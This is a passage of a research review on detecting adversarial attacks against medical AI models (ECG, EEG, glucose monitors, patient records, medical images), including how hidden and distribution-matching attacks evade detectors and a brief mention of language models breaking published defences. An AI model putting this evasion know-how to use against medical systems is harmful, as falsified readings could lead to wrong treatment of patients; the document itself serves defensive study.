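Detection works less well on physiological signals and patient records than on medical images, and far fewer researchers have studied these uses. In *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, Watson and Al Moubayed (2021) tested the same kind of detector on images and records. It was right 99% to 100% of the time on chest X-rays but only 77% to 81% on hospital records.

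### Readings that depend on each other

Most of the tests described so far assume that inputs are independent. X-rays of different patients roughly meet this assumption, but successive readings from one patient do not.

A continuous glucose monitor, for example, measures a patient's sugar level about every five minutes. The level changes slowly, so one high reading usually follows another. Suppose a detector compares the average of the last three hours, or n = 36 readings, with the patient's long-run average. If the readings were independent, this average would vary only 1/√36, or one sixth, as much as a single reading. Now suppose that neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.9, readings two steps apart 0.9², and so on. The variance of the average is then

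Var(x̄) = (σ²/n) · [1 + 2 Σₖ (1 − k/n) · 0.9ᵏ],

where σ² is the variance of a single reading and k runs from 1 to 35. The part in square brackets would be 1 for independent readings, but here it is 14.1. The average therefore varies √14.1, or 3.8, times as much as the test assumes. If the readings follow a normal distribution, a test set to flag 5% of clean windows will flag about 60% of them.

A permutation test has the same problem. The original groups come from two separate stretches of time, before and after lunch, so they differ for ordinary reasons. Shuffling mixes readings from both periods, which makes the shuffled groups look alike. The statistic for the original groups therefore often exceeds those for the shuffled groups, even without an attack.

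One way to handle dependence between readings is the wild bootstrap, which Gao's group used for repeated versions of one photograph. Another is to shuffle whole days or whole patients instead of single readings. This keeps neighbouring readings together but leaves far fewer units to shuffle, since a week of glucose monitoring provides 2,016 readings but only seven days.

### Personal baselines and harmless anomalies

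Patients also differ. Suppose one patient's glucose averages 110 mg/dL with a standard deviation of 15, and another's averages 160 with a standard deviation of 30. If a detector pools equal numbers of their readings, it will use an average of 135 and a standard deviation of about 34. If an attacker raises one of the first patient's readings to 170, the altered value is four standard deviations above that patient's own average but only one above the pooled average, so the detector misses it. An unaltered reading of 210 from the second patient is unremarkable for that person but more than two standard deviations above the pooled average, so the detector may flag it.

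Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ROAST*, measured how common unusual but genuine readings are. They used glucose records from 12 people with type 1 diabetes and two large collections of hospital data, one for predicting death and one for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each measurement x they computed

M = 0.6745 · (x − median) / (median distance from the median),

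and counted x as an outlier if M was above 3.5 or below −3.5. In a normal distribution, about 0.05% of values lie that far out.

| Data | Outliers, average patient | Outliers, patient with the most |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 11.9% | 19.3% |
| Hospital deaths | 6.3% | 23.0% |
| Sepsis | 4.8% | 37.2% |

None of these values came from an attack. Some may reflect serious illness, and others may reflect meals, exercise, drugs or sensor faults.

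The features inside a neural network can carry a patient's identity too. *Interpatient ECG Heartbeat Classification with an Adversarial Convolutional Neural Network* describes a network trained to recognise types of heartbeat while hiding which of 47 patients each beat came from. "Adversarial" in the title refers to this training method, not to an attack. Hiding the patient's identity improved accuracy on new patients. Features learned without this method therefore seem to describe the person as well as the heartbeat, and a detector that measures distances between features may flag heartbeats from a new patient just because the patient is new.

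A detector could learn a separate baseline for each patient, but it would have none on the patient's first day, and treatment can change the baseline later.

Portable monitors add their own noise. *Enhancing ECG Classification Robustness with Lightweight Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Filters* (2025) reports that moving electrodes and muscle activity can make an ECG unfit for analysis. It also reports that models often give confident wrong answers on such recordings and on heart diseases absent from their training data. A detector may be right to flag these recordings even though they are not attacks.

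### Smooth attacks on electrocardiograms

An ordinary attack such as PGD changes each measurement separately, so it can raise one voltage and lower the next. Han and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*, pointed out that this leaves square-edged steps that a heart would not produce. Their attack smooths the perturbation with Gaussian filters, which average neighbouring values, and searches for one that still fools the model after smoothing.

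For example, the perturbation +10, −10, +10, +10, +10 contains jumps of 20 between neighbours. Replacing each of the three middle values with half its old value plus a quarter of each neighbour's gives 0, 5 and 10. The largest jump among these three values falls from 20 to 5, so a detector that looks for jagged edges has less to find.

Smooth attacks fooled one network 74% of the time. An earlier version of the study, *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019), also showed how to combine and alter known adversarial ECGs to make new ones, so a list of known attacks would give little protection. *Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training* (2022) describes two other ways to smooth attacks. One attack builds smoothness into its objective, and the other filters out high frequencies and needs no access to the model's internals.

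Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, tested whether disagreement between networks could reveal such attacks. They trained several networks, called an ensemble, for the same task and computed

I = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction),

where H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. Suppose one network gives an irregular rhythm a probability of 0.95 and another gives it 0.05. The average is 0.5, with an entropy of 0.69, while each separate prediction has an entropy of 0.20, so I = 0.49. If both networks answer 0.95, I = 0. It is also 0 if both answer 0.5, so the score measures disagreement and not doubt.

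An attack that fools every network in the same way causes no disagreement, so it goes undetected. Wiedeman and Wang therefore tried to make their networks rely on different features. They penalised networks whose features were correlated, and gave different networks different frequency bands of the ECG.

Wiedeman and Wang tested the ensembles on single-lead recordings with four classes (normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythm and noise) and on 12-lead recordings with nine. The attacker had full access to every network. They averaged their results over all uncertainty thresholds from 0 to 1, and the shares of flagged recordings given below are calculated from those averages. The weaker and stronger attacks had sizes of 10 and 50 for the single-lead recordings, and 0.025 and 0.05 for the 12-lead recordings, which use a different scale.

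| Recordings | Ensemble | Clean | Weaker smooth attack | Stronger smooth attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-lead | Ordinary | 7% | 12% | 18% |
| Single-lead | Diversified | 10% | 21% | 66% |
| 12-lead | Ordinary | 14% | 25% | 32% |
| 12-lead | Diversified | 23% | 60% | 70% |

Making the networks more different helped a great deal, but it also raised the false-alarm rate. Weak attacks on single-lead ECGs remained hard to catch, although they did less damage. The diversified ensemble still classified 67% of those recordings correctly, compared with only 4% under the stronger attack. The detection figures are averages over all thresholds, so they don't show how many attacks the ensemble would catch at a fixed false-alarm rate, such as 5%.

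A detector can also be trained on altered heartbeats. In one experiment with a standard collection of ECGs from 47 patients, one network generated slightly altered beats while another learned to recognise them. When beats from the same patients appeared in both training and testing, the detector caught 93% of altered beats and wrongly flagged 17% of real ones. On patients who were not in the training data, it caught 91% of altered beats but wrongly flagged 36% of real ones. The altered beats in the test came from the same generator used in training, so a different attack might have been harder to detect.

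Detectors can also check one signal against another. ECG and blood pressure signals follow the same heartbeats, so an attacker who changes only the ECG may leave a mismatch. One such detector was over 98% accurate, but it needed separate training for each wearer and a blood pressure signal that the attacker could not alter.

### Brain signals

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. A brain-computer interface translates these signals into commands, for instance to steer a wheelchair. Chen and Wu described the first tests of adversarial detection for these systems in *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*.

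Chen and Wu used two public data sets. In one, 16 people saw good or bad feedback, and the model had to identify which kind from their brain signals. In the other, nine people imagined moving their left hand, right hand, feet or tongue. For each test, Chen and Wu left one person out of the training data and tested the detector on that person.

Three of the attacks, FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, had full access to the model. The fourth was FGSM prepared on a substitute model. Each attack could change the standardised signal by at most 0.1. The detectors used three scores developed for photographs: dropout uncertainty, LID and Mahalanobis distance. The table gives the range of AUCs over three networks or, for the fourth attack, over nine combinations of network and substitute.

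| Attack | Task | Dropout uncertainty | LID | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Feedback | 0.92–1.00 | 0.89–0.96 | 0.67–0.94 |
| FGSM | Imagined movement | 0.61–0.73 | 0.77–0.92 | 0.64–0.92 |
| PGD | Feedback | 0.94–1.00 | 0.90–0.97 | 0.71–0.94 |
| PGD | Imagined movement | 0.66–0.92 | 0.56–0.95 | 0.75–0.97 |
| Carlini-Wagner | Feedback | 0.70–0.77 | 0.82–0.91 | 0.85–0.92 |
| Carlini-Wagner | Imagined movement | 0.56–0.63 | 0.72–0.80 | 0.69–0.82 |
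| FGSM, substitute model | Feedback | 0.48–0.61 | 0.57–0.79 | 0.48–0.53 |
| FGSM, substitute model | Imagined movement | 0.46–0.71 | 0.62–0.87 | 0.53–0.81 |

No score worked well in every row. Dropout uncertainty was almost perfect against PGD on the feedback task but close to guessing against the Carlini-Wagner attack on imagined movements. The Carlini-Wagner attack also made much smaller changes, with perturbations on the feedback task about a tenth as large as FGSM's by straight-line distance.

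Attacks prepared on a substitute model were the hardest to detect, and Mahalanobis distance was mostly useless against them. This is partly because many of these attacks failed, and Chen and Wu included the failed attempts when they tested the detectors. For attacks with full access to the model, they included only the successful ones. On the feedback task, one substitute-model attack lowered a network's accuracy only from 66% to 58%.

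LID did best against these attacks, and Chen and Wu suggest that differences between people's baselines may explain why. Mahalanobis distance compares a new person's signals with averages from other people. LID compares them with other signals in the same test batch, so it depends less on how the new person differs from the people in the training data.

Detectors trained on FGSM attacks worked about as well against PGD but often failed against Carlini-Wagner. On the feedback task, dropout uncertainty had an AUC of only 0.23 to 0.31 against Carlini-Wagner, which is worse than chance. The same reversal occurred with photographs.

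The medical models were also weak, classifying only about 45% of clean imagined movements correctly, compared with 25% for guessing among four choices. Chen and Wu report AUCs but not false-alarm rates, so the results don't show how often a wheelchair user would have to repeat a command because of a false alarm. More recent EEG research has also looked at making the model itself harder to fool. For example, *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (Chowdhury and Hossain, 2026) proposes a small network that keeps more of its accuracy under attack than three existing designs.

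### Glucose monitors and intensive care

If an attacker makes a normal glucose level look high, the software may recommend insulin that the patient doesn't need, and the patient's blood sugar can fall dangerously low. Elnawawy and colleagues simulated an attacker who breaks into the link between sensor and phone and raises the readings. They also altered heart rates in the sepsis data and pacemaker rates in the data on hospital deaths.

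In one study, attacks were harder to detect in some patients than in others, depending on their ordinary readings. One participant's glucose was often above 130 mg/dL without any attack. A detector trained on all 12 participants missed many of this person's false high readings because similar values were already in the clean data.

The ROAST method trains the detector only on patients whose data make attacks easier to see. It simulates an attack on each patient and scores its impact by the size of the change and how strongly the altered measurement is linked to the outcome. It then divides the patients into two groups and trains on the group with the lower impact, adding some attacked readings from the same patients. For glucose, this left 3 of the 12 participants to train on.

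ROAST leaves the more vulnerable patients out of the data used to train detectors. Averaged over three data sets, four attacks and five detectors, it caught 71% of attacks on these patients and 72% of attacks on the less vulnerable ones. Detectors trained on clean data from everyone caught 65% of attacks on the more vulnerable patients, so excluding these patients from training did not reduce their protection on average. The attacks came from FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and URET, a tool that searches for damaging changes without using the model's gradient.

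False alarms make these detection rates less impressive. For four of the five detectors, the researchers chose settings that treat about half of the training data as abnormal. With such a setting, a detector trained only on clean data should also flag about half of new clean readings. For a glucose monitor that takes 288 readings a day, that would be about 144 false alarms a day. Catching 65% of attacks is then not much better than flagging half of the readings at random, which would catch about 50%.

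Elnawawy and colleagues report precision instead of false-alarm rates. In the FGSM tests, ROAST lowered the precision of a nearest-neighbour detector from 0.60 to 0.39, so most of its alarms were false. The precision of a one-class support vector machine stayed at 0.54. MAD-GAN, a neural network that examines 12 consecutive readings together, had a precision of 0.9996 with or without ROAST. This suggests that the order of the readings helps detection, although precision also depends on how many of the test readings are adversarial.

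Some of the attacks may also have been too easy to detect. The researchers restricted the false pacemaker rates to between 150 and 200 beats per minute, but the highest genuine rate in the data was 130. A rule that flags any rate above 130 would catch every false value without any false alarms on those data. The glucose attack is more realistic because its false values overlap with genuine ones.

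### Why records need different tests

Patient records contain categories, missing values and entries that must agree with one another. A diagnosis code can't change by 1/255, so the usual perturbation size ε has no direct meaning. Researchers can instead limit how many entries the attacker changes.

Measuring the similarity of two records is also harder. If software numbers diagnoses alphabetically, asthma and atrial fibrillation may get adjacent numbers even though the diseases have little in common. Counting matching entries avoids this false closeness but creates another problem. If each patient has ten of 1,000 possible codes, two patients with no diagnosis in common still match on the 980 codes that neither has. A better measure divides the number of shared codes by the number that either patient has, which here gives 0 instead of 0.98. An MMD test could compare groups of records using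 a kernel based on such a measure.

Doctors usually order a blood test because they suspect something, so the lack of a result is also information about the patient. If software fills every gap with the average, a change in how often doctors order the test will look like a change in the patients' blood. Recording separately whether each result exists makes it possible to distinguish these changes.

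Logical rules can catch some attacks without statistics. For example, a patient cannot be discharged before being admitted, and diastolic blood pressure cannot exceed systolic. But typing errors also break these rules, and a careful attacker will obey them.

### Explanation-based detection on records

Watson and Al Moubayed used SHAP values, which divide a model's prediction among its inputs, to look for attacks. Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of death at 0.2 with no information, 0.3 from age alone, 0.5 from a blood result alone, and 0.8 from both. Age adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes after the blood result, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.2. The blood result's SHAP value, calculated the same way, is 0.4. An attack that makes the model rely on unusual entries should change these values even if the record looks normal.

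The researchers tested the idea on two collections of records. MIMIC-III covers intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital, and the model predicted whether the patient would die. The Henan-Renmin data contain 62 measurements for each of 110,300 patients, and the model predicted high blood pressure. The LAVA attack changes as few entries as possible and avoids those that an expert would easily notice. It reduced the models' accuracy from 81% to 43% and from 73% to 44%.

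The table gives the accuracy of each detector on equal numbers of clean and altered inputs. For X-rays, it shows the range over PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks, with each detector trained on the attack used to test it.

| Detector | MIMIC-III | Henan-Renmin | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values, network trained on attacks | 77% | 81% | 99–100% |
| SHAP values, autoencoder | 65% | 53% | 79% |
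| SHAP values, variational autoencoder | 66% | 53% | 85–88% |
| Kernel density | 67% | 67% | 83–84% |

An autoencoder learns to compress and rebuild its input. Watson and Al Moubayed trained one on the SHAP values of clean records only, so it should rebuild those of altered records less accurately. They present this version as able to detect unseen attacks, and on X-rays it performed almost equally well when they switched attacks. On patient records, however, it did slightly worse than kernel density on MIMIC-III and little better than guessing on the Henan-Renmin data. They also used altered examples to decide how large a rebuilding error should count as suspicious, so the method still relied on some attack data.

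The best MIMIC-III detector would flag 23% of clean records if its threshold were set so that it missed the same share of attacked ones. Watson and Al Moubayed think attacks on records are harder to detect because LAVA changes SHAP values less than the image attacks do. Failed attacks may also have made detection harder, because the MIMIC-III model was still right on 43% of the altered records, while PGD caused the X-ray model to misclassify every altered image.

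*RADAR* (Wang et al., 2020) had already presented a detector for records that follow patients over time when Watson and Al Moubayed thought theirs was the first to work effectively on health records. Both detectors use an autoencoder, and the one in *RADAR* is of a type designed for sequences. Grosse's earlier microRNA experiment was an easier test because it used groups of records, each with only five numbers, and the changes were fairly large.

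### Altered text

*Learning to Discriminate Adversarial Examples by Sensitivity Inconsistency in IoHT Systems* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector for adversarial text, intended for medical records and prescriptions. Like the noise tests for images, it relies on attacked inputs lying near a decision boundary. It finds the words that most affect the model's output, hides them one at a time and measures how much the output changes.

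The detector hides one word at a time and measures how much the model's prediction changes, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a variant of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Suppose a model gives a note a 0.9 probability of describing pneumonia. If hiding a word lowers this to 0.8, the divergence is about 0.01. If it lowers the probability to 0.3, the divergence is about 0.2, and the detector makes the value negative because the model's answer has changed. A classifier trained on clean and altered texts then combines the values for several words.

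Zhang and colleagues' detector caught up to 99.7% of altered texts, with an F1 score of up to 97.8%. If both figures come from the same test, with equal numbers of clean and altered texts, the false-alarm rate was about 4%. When they changed the attack, the model and the type of text between training and testing, the detection rate and F1 score stayed above 85%.

However, the texts were film reviews, news articles and business reviews, not medical notes. Hiding one word seldom reverses the meaning of a film review, which often repeats its opinion in many words, but hiding "excluded" in a radiology report that reads "fracture excluded" leaves only "fracture". Zhang and colleagues warn that important words in short, clean texts are sensitive to changes, which makes false alarms more likely. The method may therefore do worse on brief clinical notes than on film reviews.

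### Comparison with the evidence on images

There is less evidence on signals and records than on images. The survey by Dong and colleagues covers eleven detection studies on medical images alone. This section describes fewer than ten experiments on signals and records, and no two used both the same data and the same attack, so none confirms another's result.

Some of these experiments separate training data from test data better than the image experiments do. Chen and Wu tested every EEG detector on people whose recordings were not in its training data, and Elnawawy and colleagues trained on earlier readings and tested on later ones. This may partly explain why their results fall short of the near-perfect scores on images.

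The attacks also differ. The image attacks that Ma and colleagues tested disturb a wide area outside the diseased region. A record with 62 measurements has no such area, and LAVA changes only a few of its entries.

In *A Review of Adversarial Example Detection in IoT Sensor Networks*, Xu and Li (2026) warn against assuming that results on images apply to sensor data. They note that researchers have tested many detectors only on still images, and that a method based on reconstruction error may be stable on images but react strongly to normal changes in a time series. They also warn that some detectors do much worse against an attacker who takes them into account. Elnawawy and colleagues did not test against such an attacker, and neither did Watson and Al Moubayed or Chen and Wu.

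None of the signal experiments used the small-window tests that worked well on photographs, and none of the experiments in this section tested altered clinical notes or insurance claims. There is also little evidence on whether a detector can distinguish an attack from a loose electrode. Wiedeman and Wang's single-lead data include recordings labelled as noise, but their averages combine these with the other recordings.

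## Are adversarial inputs inherently different from clean ones?

Every detector described so far works only if adversarial inputs differ measurably from clean ones. They almost always differ in some way, but the difference may show only across thousands of inputs, or in something the detector does not measure. Attackers who tried to hide it have largely succeeded, even on medical images.

### The argument that they must differ

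Grosse and colleagues argued in four steps that an attack must leave a statistical trace:

1. Each class of input, such as chest X-rays that show pneumonia, has a real distribution. A model sees only a limited number of examples, so it learns an approximation of this distribution.
2. Attackers exploit the gap between the two. An altered X-ray still shows pneumonia, but it does not fit what the model has learned about pneumonia.
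3. If adversarial X-rays did follow the learned distribution, the model would classify them correctly and they would not be adversarial. Their distribution must therefore be different.
4. Some tests can detect any difference between two distributions, given enough data. Such a test will eventually detect the attack.

They concluded that, in theory, an attacker cannot mislead a statistical test. They acknowledged that the test might need infinitely many inputs, and left it to experiments to determine how many are needed in practice.

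The argument assumes that a model classifies all clean data correctly, which no real model does. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of clean chest X-rays, and each X-ray has one correct diagnosis. The model is wrong on every successful adversarial X-ray, so the two distributions still differ greatly. A detector that flagged exactly the X-rays the model gets wrong would catch every successful attack, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. But the detector would have to know the correct diagnosis, so a hospital could use it to read the X-rays in place of the model.

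The difference may also be missing from the numbers the detector examines, for instance if an attack gives a pneumonia X-ray the same last-layer features as a healthy one.

### How much data it takes to see a difference

Suppose a detector measures 100 independent features. Each has a standard deviation of 1 in clean images, and an attack raises each by 0.1. One feature is almost useless by itself, with an AUC of 0.53. If the detector knows which way every feature moves, it can add them up. The sum rises by 100 × 0.1 = 10, and its standard deviation is √100 = 10, so the attack moves the total by one standard deviation. The AUC is then

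Φ(1/√2) = 0.76,

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector would catch only 26% of the adversarial images.

Averaging the totals of 25 images divides the standard deviation by √25 = 5. The averages for clean and adversarial windows are then five standard deviations apart, and a test with the same false-alarm rate would miss fewer than one attacked window in a thousand. If an attack moves the score of one image by s standard deviations, separating the averages by five standard deviations takes (5/s)² images. For s = 0.1 that is 2,500 images. Smaller shifts take more images, so no fixed number is enough for every attack.

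This calculation assumes that the attack moves every image in the same direction. If the direction varies, the spread can change while the average stays the same. The table compares three attacks that move each image equally far. For the two attacks that leave the average unchanged, the detector measures spread instead.

| Direction of the change | AUC for one image | Images needed for a separation of five standard deviations |
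|---|---|---|
| The same in every image | 0.76 | 25 |
| Along one known line, half the images each way | 0.64 | 50 |
| Random and different in each image | 0.52 | 5,000 |

Moving images both ways along one line raises the variance along that line from 1 to 2, but moving each image in its own random direction raises the variance of every feature only from 1 to 1.01.

Standard attacks on medical models behave more like the first row. *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks* gives a short proof for models with two classes. Let wᵢ₀ and wᵢ₁ be the weights that connect feature i in the last inner layer to the two classes, and let p₁ be the model's probability for class 1. If the attacker wants the model to answer "class 1", the gradient of the error with respect to feature i is

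(1 − p₁)(wᵢ₀ − wᵢ₁).

The weights are fixed and 1 − p₁ is always positive, so the gradient can change in size but not in sign. Each step of a standard attack therefore tends to push the features in the same direction in every image, until they are far from those of clean images. This happens because the attacker is only trying to cause a wrong answer. An attacker who also tries to avoid detection need not push the features so far from clean ones.

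### Signs that came from the data or the attack

Some apparent signs of an attack have turned out to be quirks of a data set. One early detector used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a mixture of patterns, ranked by how much they vary between images. The lowest-ranked patterns were much stronger in adversarial handwritten digits than in clean ones.

Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the blank border around each digit. Border pixels are almost always exactly 0 in clean digits, but the attack made them slightly positive. The last 74 of the 784 patterns mainly describe the border and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the clean training digits, so even a tiny amount of them is noticeable. On CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no such border, they found no detectable difference. Retinal photographs often have a black surround, so a detector trained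 on them could also rely on changes to blank pixels.

Kernel density detection, which flags an image if few clean images have similar features, also failed on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner compared each photograph with a closely matching adversarial version. In 80% of cases the adversarial version had the higher density, so it looked more normal than the original. Feinman and colleagues had found the opposite, with density falling for 92% of the photographs altered by a Carlini-Wagner attack. The two teams may have used different networks or attack settings, but Carlini and Wagner's result shows that an attack does not have to lower the density.

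### Ten detectors against informed attackers

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers who did not know about the detector, attackers who knew its type and how it was trained, and attackers with full access to it. Six of the ten did much worse than their developers had reported, even when the attacker was unaware of them. Attackers with full access defeated all ten. Five detectors added no protection, three added a little, and two added substantial protection, but only on simple images.

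A weak test can make a detector look better than it is. Grosse and colleagues built a detector by adding an "adversarial" class to the model, and they tested it against an attacker with access to the defended model. On breast-cancer blood samples, a neural network with the extra class flagged or correctly classified 99.3% of the samples that FGSM had altered at the strongest setting. But FGSM takes only one step. Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack and fooled this kind of detector on every digit they tried, and they had to change the digits only 10% more than without the detector.

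Dropout uncertainty, which measures how much a model's answer varies when parts of the network switch off at random, was the hardest detector to evade. It caught 60% of the attacks in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt. A better attempt evaded it 98% of the time, so the first result overstated how secure the detector was.

### Hidden attacks on medical images

In the medical experiments, Ma and colleagues and others had reported detection AUCs close to 1 against attackers who were not trying to evade detection. Yao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, tested attacks designed to evade it. Their method, the hierarchical feature constraint, extends the group's earlier work on retinal photographs and chest X-rays. The new experiments also included 1,486 CT scans of patients with bleeding in the brain.

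The attacker had full access to the medical model but did not know which detector protected it, and could change each pixel by at most 1/256, about one grey level. The table gives AUCs for PGD, with the ordinary attack first in each cell and the hidden one second.

| Detector | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Brain CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.99 / 0.73 | 1.00 / 0.82 | 1.00 / 0.62 |
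| Mahalanobis distance | 1.00 / 0.04 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 |
| LID | 1.00 / 0.73 | 1.00 / 0.49 | 1.00 / 0.49 |
| Support vector machine on features | 1.00 / 0.23 | 1.00 / 0.06 | 1.00 / 0.76 |
| Neural network on features | 1.00 / 0.59 | 1.00 / 0.34 | not reported |
| Dropout uncertainty | 0.62 / 0.36 | 0.49 / 0.26 | 1.00 / 0.44 |

The hidden attacks fooled the medical models on 91% to 100% of images. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, no detector caught more than 52% of the attacked images, and most caught less than a quarter.

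Where the AUC is 0.00, every altered scan looked more normal than every clean one because its features lay closer to the average. A hospital that also flagged unusually small distances from the average would have caught these attacks, although an attacker who knew the rule could adapt to it. Yao and colleagues trained the detectors on ordinary attacks, so retraining them on hidden ones might recover some of the lost performance.

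Most detectors' performance dropped more on chest X-rays than on everyday photographs. On CIFAR-10, even with a cap eight times as large, Mahalanobis distance still had an AUC of 0.83 against hidden attacks, and the neural network had 0.87. Kernel density, however, did worse on the photographs.

The likely reason is that the features of medical images are easier to change. *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint* describes a test in which an attacker tried to raise the average activity in a late layer by changing each pixel by no more than 1/256. The activity rose to about 5.5 times its normal value for retinal photographs, but only to 1.4 times for CIFAR-10. This sensitivity makes ordinary attacks on medical images easy to detect, but it also helps a careful attacker avoid detection. The near-perfect detection of medical attacks therefore seems to depend heavily on how standard attacks behave,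 and the similarity of clean scans is not enough to guarantee it.

### Evading tests on groups

Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, designed an attack against window tests. They call it the statistical indistinguishability attack because the altered images, taken together, have nearly the same distribution of features as clean images throughout the network.

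They tested the new attack on three network designs and two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, with ε = 0.03 (just under eight grey levels). The attacker had full access to the classifier. In an initial test on CIFAR-10, the repaired MMD test of Gao and colleagues had detected every window of 30 to 50 images altered by ordinary attacks. With windows of 100 images, it detected at most 1% of the new attacks, below its nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. With 300 images, it detected 0% to 6% on five of the six combinations of network and data, and 28% on the sixth. The attack still fooled the classifiers on 94% to 100% of images.

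Some difference between adversarial and clean inputs remained, as Grosse and colleagues' argument implies. With 2,000 adversarial photographs, half for tuning and half for testing, Gao's test caught 78% of the attacked windows with a false-alarm rate of 4%. But an insurer or hospital that receives a few altered scans a month would never collect that many.

The attack also worked against detectors that score one image at a time. When set to catch 95% of the altered photographs, kernel density also flagged 95% of clean ones, which is no better than guessing. At the same detection rate, a detector based on how noise shifts the log-odds flagged 88% of clean photographs. When set to catch 95% of ordinary PGD attacks, the two detectors flagged 40% and 56% of clean photographs, respectively.

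Gao's group found that its test withstood an informed attacker, but a different attack later defeated it. Zhou and colleagues followed the same attack strategy as Gao's group when they reported that the newer USAD test withstood an informed attacker, so their result is not strong evidence that USAD would survive a different attack.

### Why detecting is nearly as hard as classifying

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that flagging an adversarial input, such as an altered scan, is not much easier than classifying it correctly if the defence has to work against every possible attack of a given size.

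A detector is robust for an X-ray up to ε if it correctly labels the clean X-ray without flagging it, and either flags or correctly labels every version altered by up to ε. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that correctly labels every version altered by up to ε/2, without flagging any.

Suppose the detector is robust up to 8/255 for a clean pneumonia X-ray, x. An attacker changes x by up to 4/255 to produce x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the label of x̂ is correct. If the detector flags x̂, the new classifier searches all images within 4/255 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and copies that image's label.

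The search always finds an image that the detector accepts, because x itself is accepted and lies within 4/255 of x̂. The label is also always right. Every image in the search lies within 4/255 of x̂, which lies within 4/255 of x, so none is more than 8/255 from x. Within that distance, the detector correctly labels every image it accepts. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

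Conversely, a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 can serve as a detector that is robust up to ε if it flags every image that lies within ε/2 of another image it would label differently.

Nobody could run the search in practice. Even if each pixel can take only nine values, from four grey levels below to four above, the number of possible versions of a 224 × 224 pixel image has almost 48,000 digits. The proof is still useful because the imaginary classifier needs no more training data than the detector did. Tramèr argues that researchers have struggled to make classifiers robust mainly because they lack data, not computing power. If so, a detector that appears to work against large perturbations should be as surprising as a classifier that works against perturbations half that size.

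Tramèr applied this reasoning to 14 published detectors. The calculation starts from the error rates that their developers reported:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false-alarm rate + share of attacks missed + model's error rate on clean data).

The next table compares the results for five of the detectors with those of the best robust classifiers of the time. Perturbation sizes are either the largest change to any pixel or the straight-line distance over all pixels.

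| Detector and images | Perturbation size | Accuracy implied by the reported results | Best classifier at half that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class, digits | 0.5 per pixel | at least 98% | 94% |
| LID, digits | 4.2 in total | at least 99% | 72% |
| Detector of Feinman and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 2.7 in total | at least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance, CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per pixel | at least 81% | 59% |
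| Log-odds under noise, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | at least 66% | 79% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. None of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. More likely, the researchers had not used strong enough attacks. Many had tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated those results as an estimate of the worst case, although they probably did not reflect it.

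Passing this check does not make a detector secure. The log-odds detector passes it, but other researchers later designed an attack that evaded it.

Developers can prove a minimum accuracy for a few defences, and the theory fits these well. One certified classifier was correct on 39% of CIFAR-10 photographs for any perturbation up to 4/255, and a certified detector handled 37% correctly for any perturbation up to 8/255.

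The proof leaves several possibilities open. A fast detector might exist even if every equally robust classifier is too slow to use. A detector may also cope with perturbations up to twice as large as a classifier can, which could matter to a hospital. The proof does not cover visible patches, because the usual measure of a patch's size does not obey the rule that two changes of 4/255 add up to at most 8/255. It concerns single images, so it does not exclude a window test that detects a long series of attacks. It also concerns the worst possible attack, and a detector that stops only careless attackers may still be worth having.

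Tramèr's definition of success penalises a detector for flagging a clean scan but not for flagging one with an almost imperceptible change. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) proposes varying the penalty for flagging an input according to the size of the perturbation. A hospital could then treat rejecting a nearly clean scan as a more serious mistake than rejecting a heavily altered one.

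### What evasion costs and what attackers know

Defenders can reply that a detector is useful if it makes attacks harder. In Grosse and colleagues' experiment with Android apps, the extra class did not catch the attacks, but the attacker had to change an average of 5.8 properties of each app instead of 2.3. On handwritten digits, the average change that Carlini and Wagner needed to evade detection, measured as Euclidean distance, rose from 2.05 to 3.68 for dropout uncertainty and 3.81 for kernel density, at which point people could begin to notice it.

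On more complex images, the larger changes needed to evade detection may not matter. Evading dropout uncertainty on CIFAR-10 took changes five times as large, but they were still invisible. The hidden attacks on medical images stayed within about one grey level. Patient records may be more like the apps, since a clinician or auditor could notice each additional false diagnosis or test result.

Attackers also need time and some skill. The statistical indistinguishability attack took ten minutes to alter 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs on an ordinary graphics card, compared with a minute and a half for PGD. Skill is becoming less of a barrier. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break published defences against adversarial inputs without human help. One system succeeded against 13% of the real defences and another against 21%. Models have improved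 a great deal since, so these figures probably understate what an unskilled attacker could now do with a model's help.

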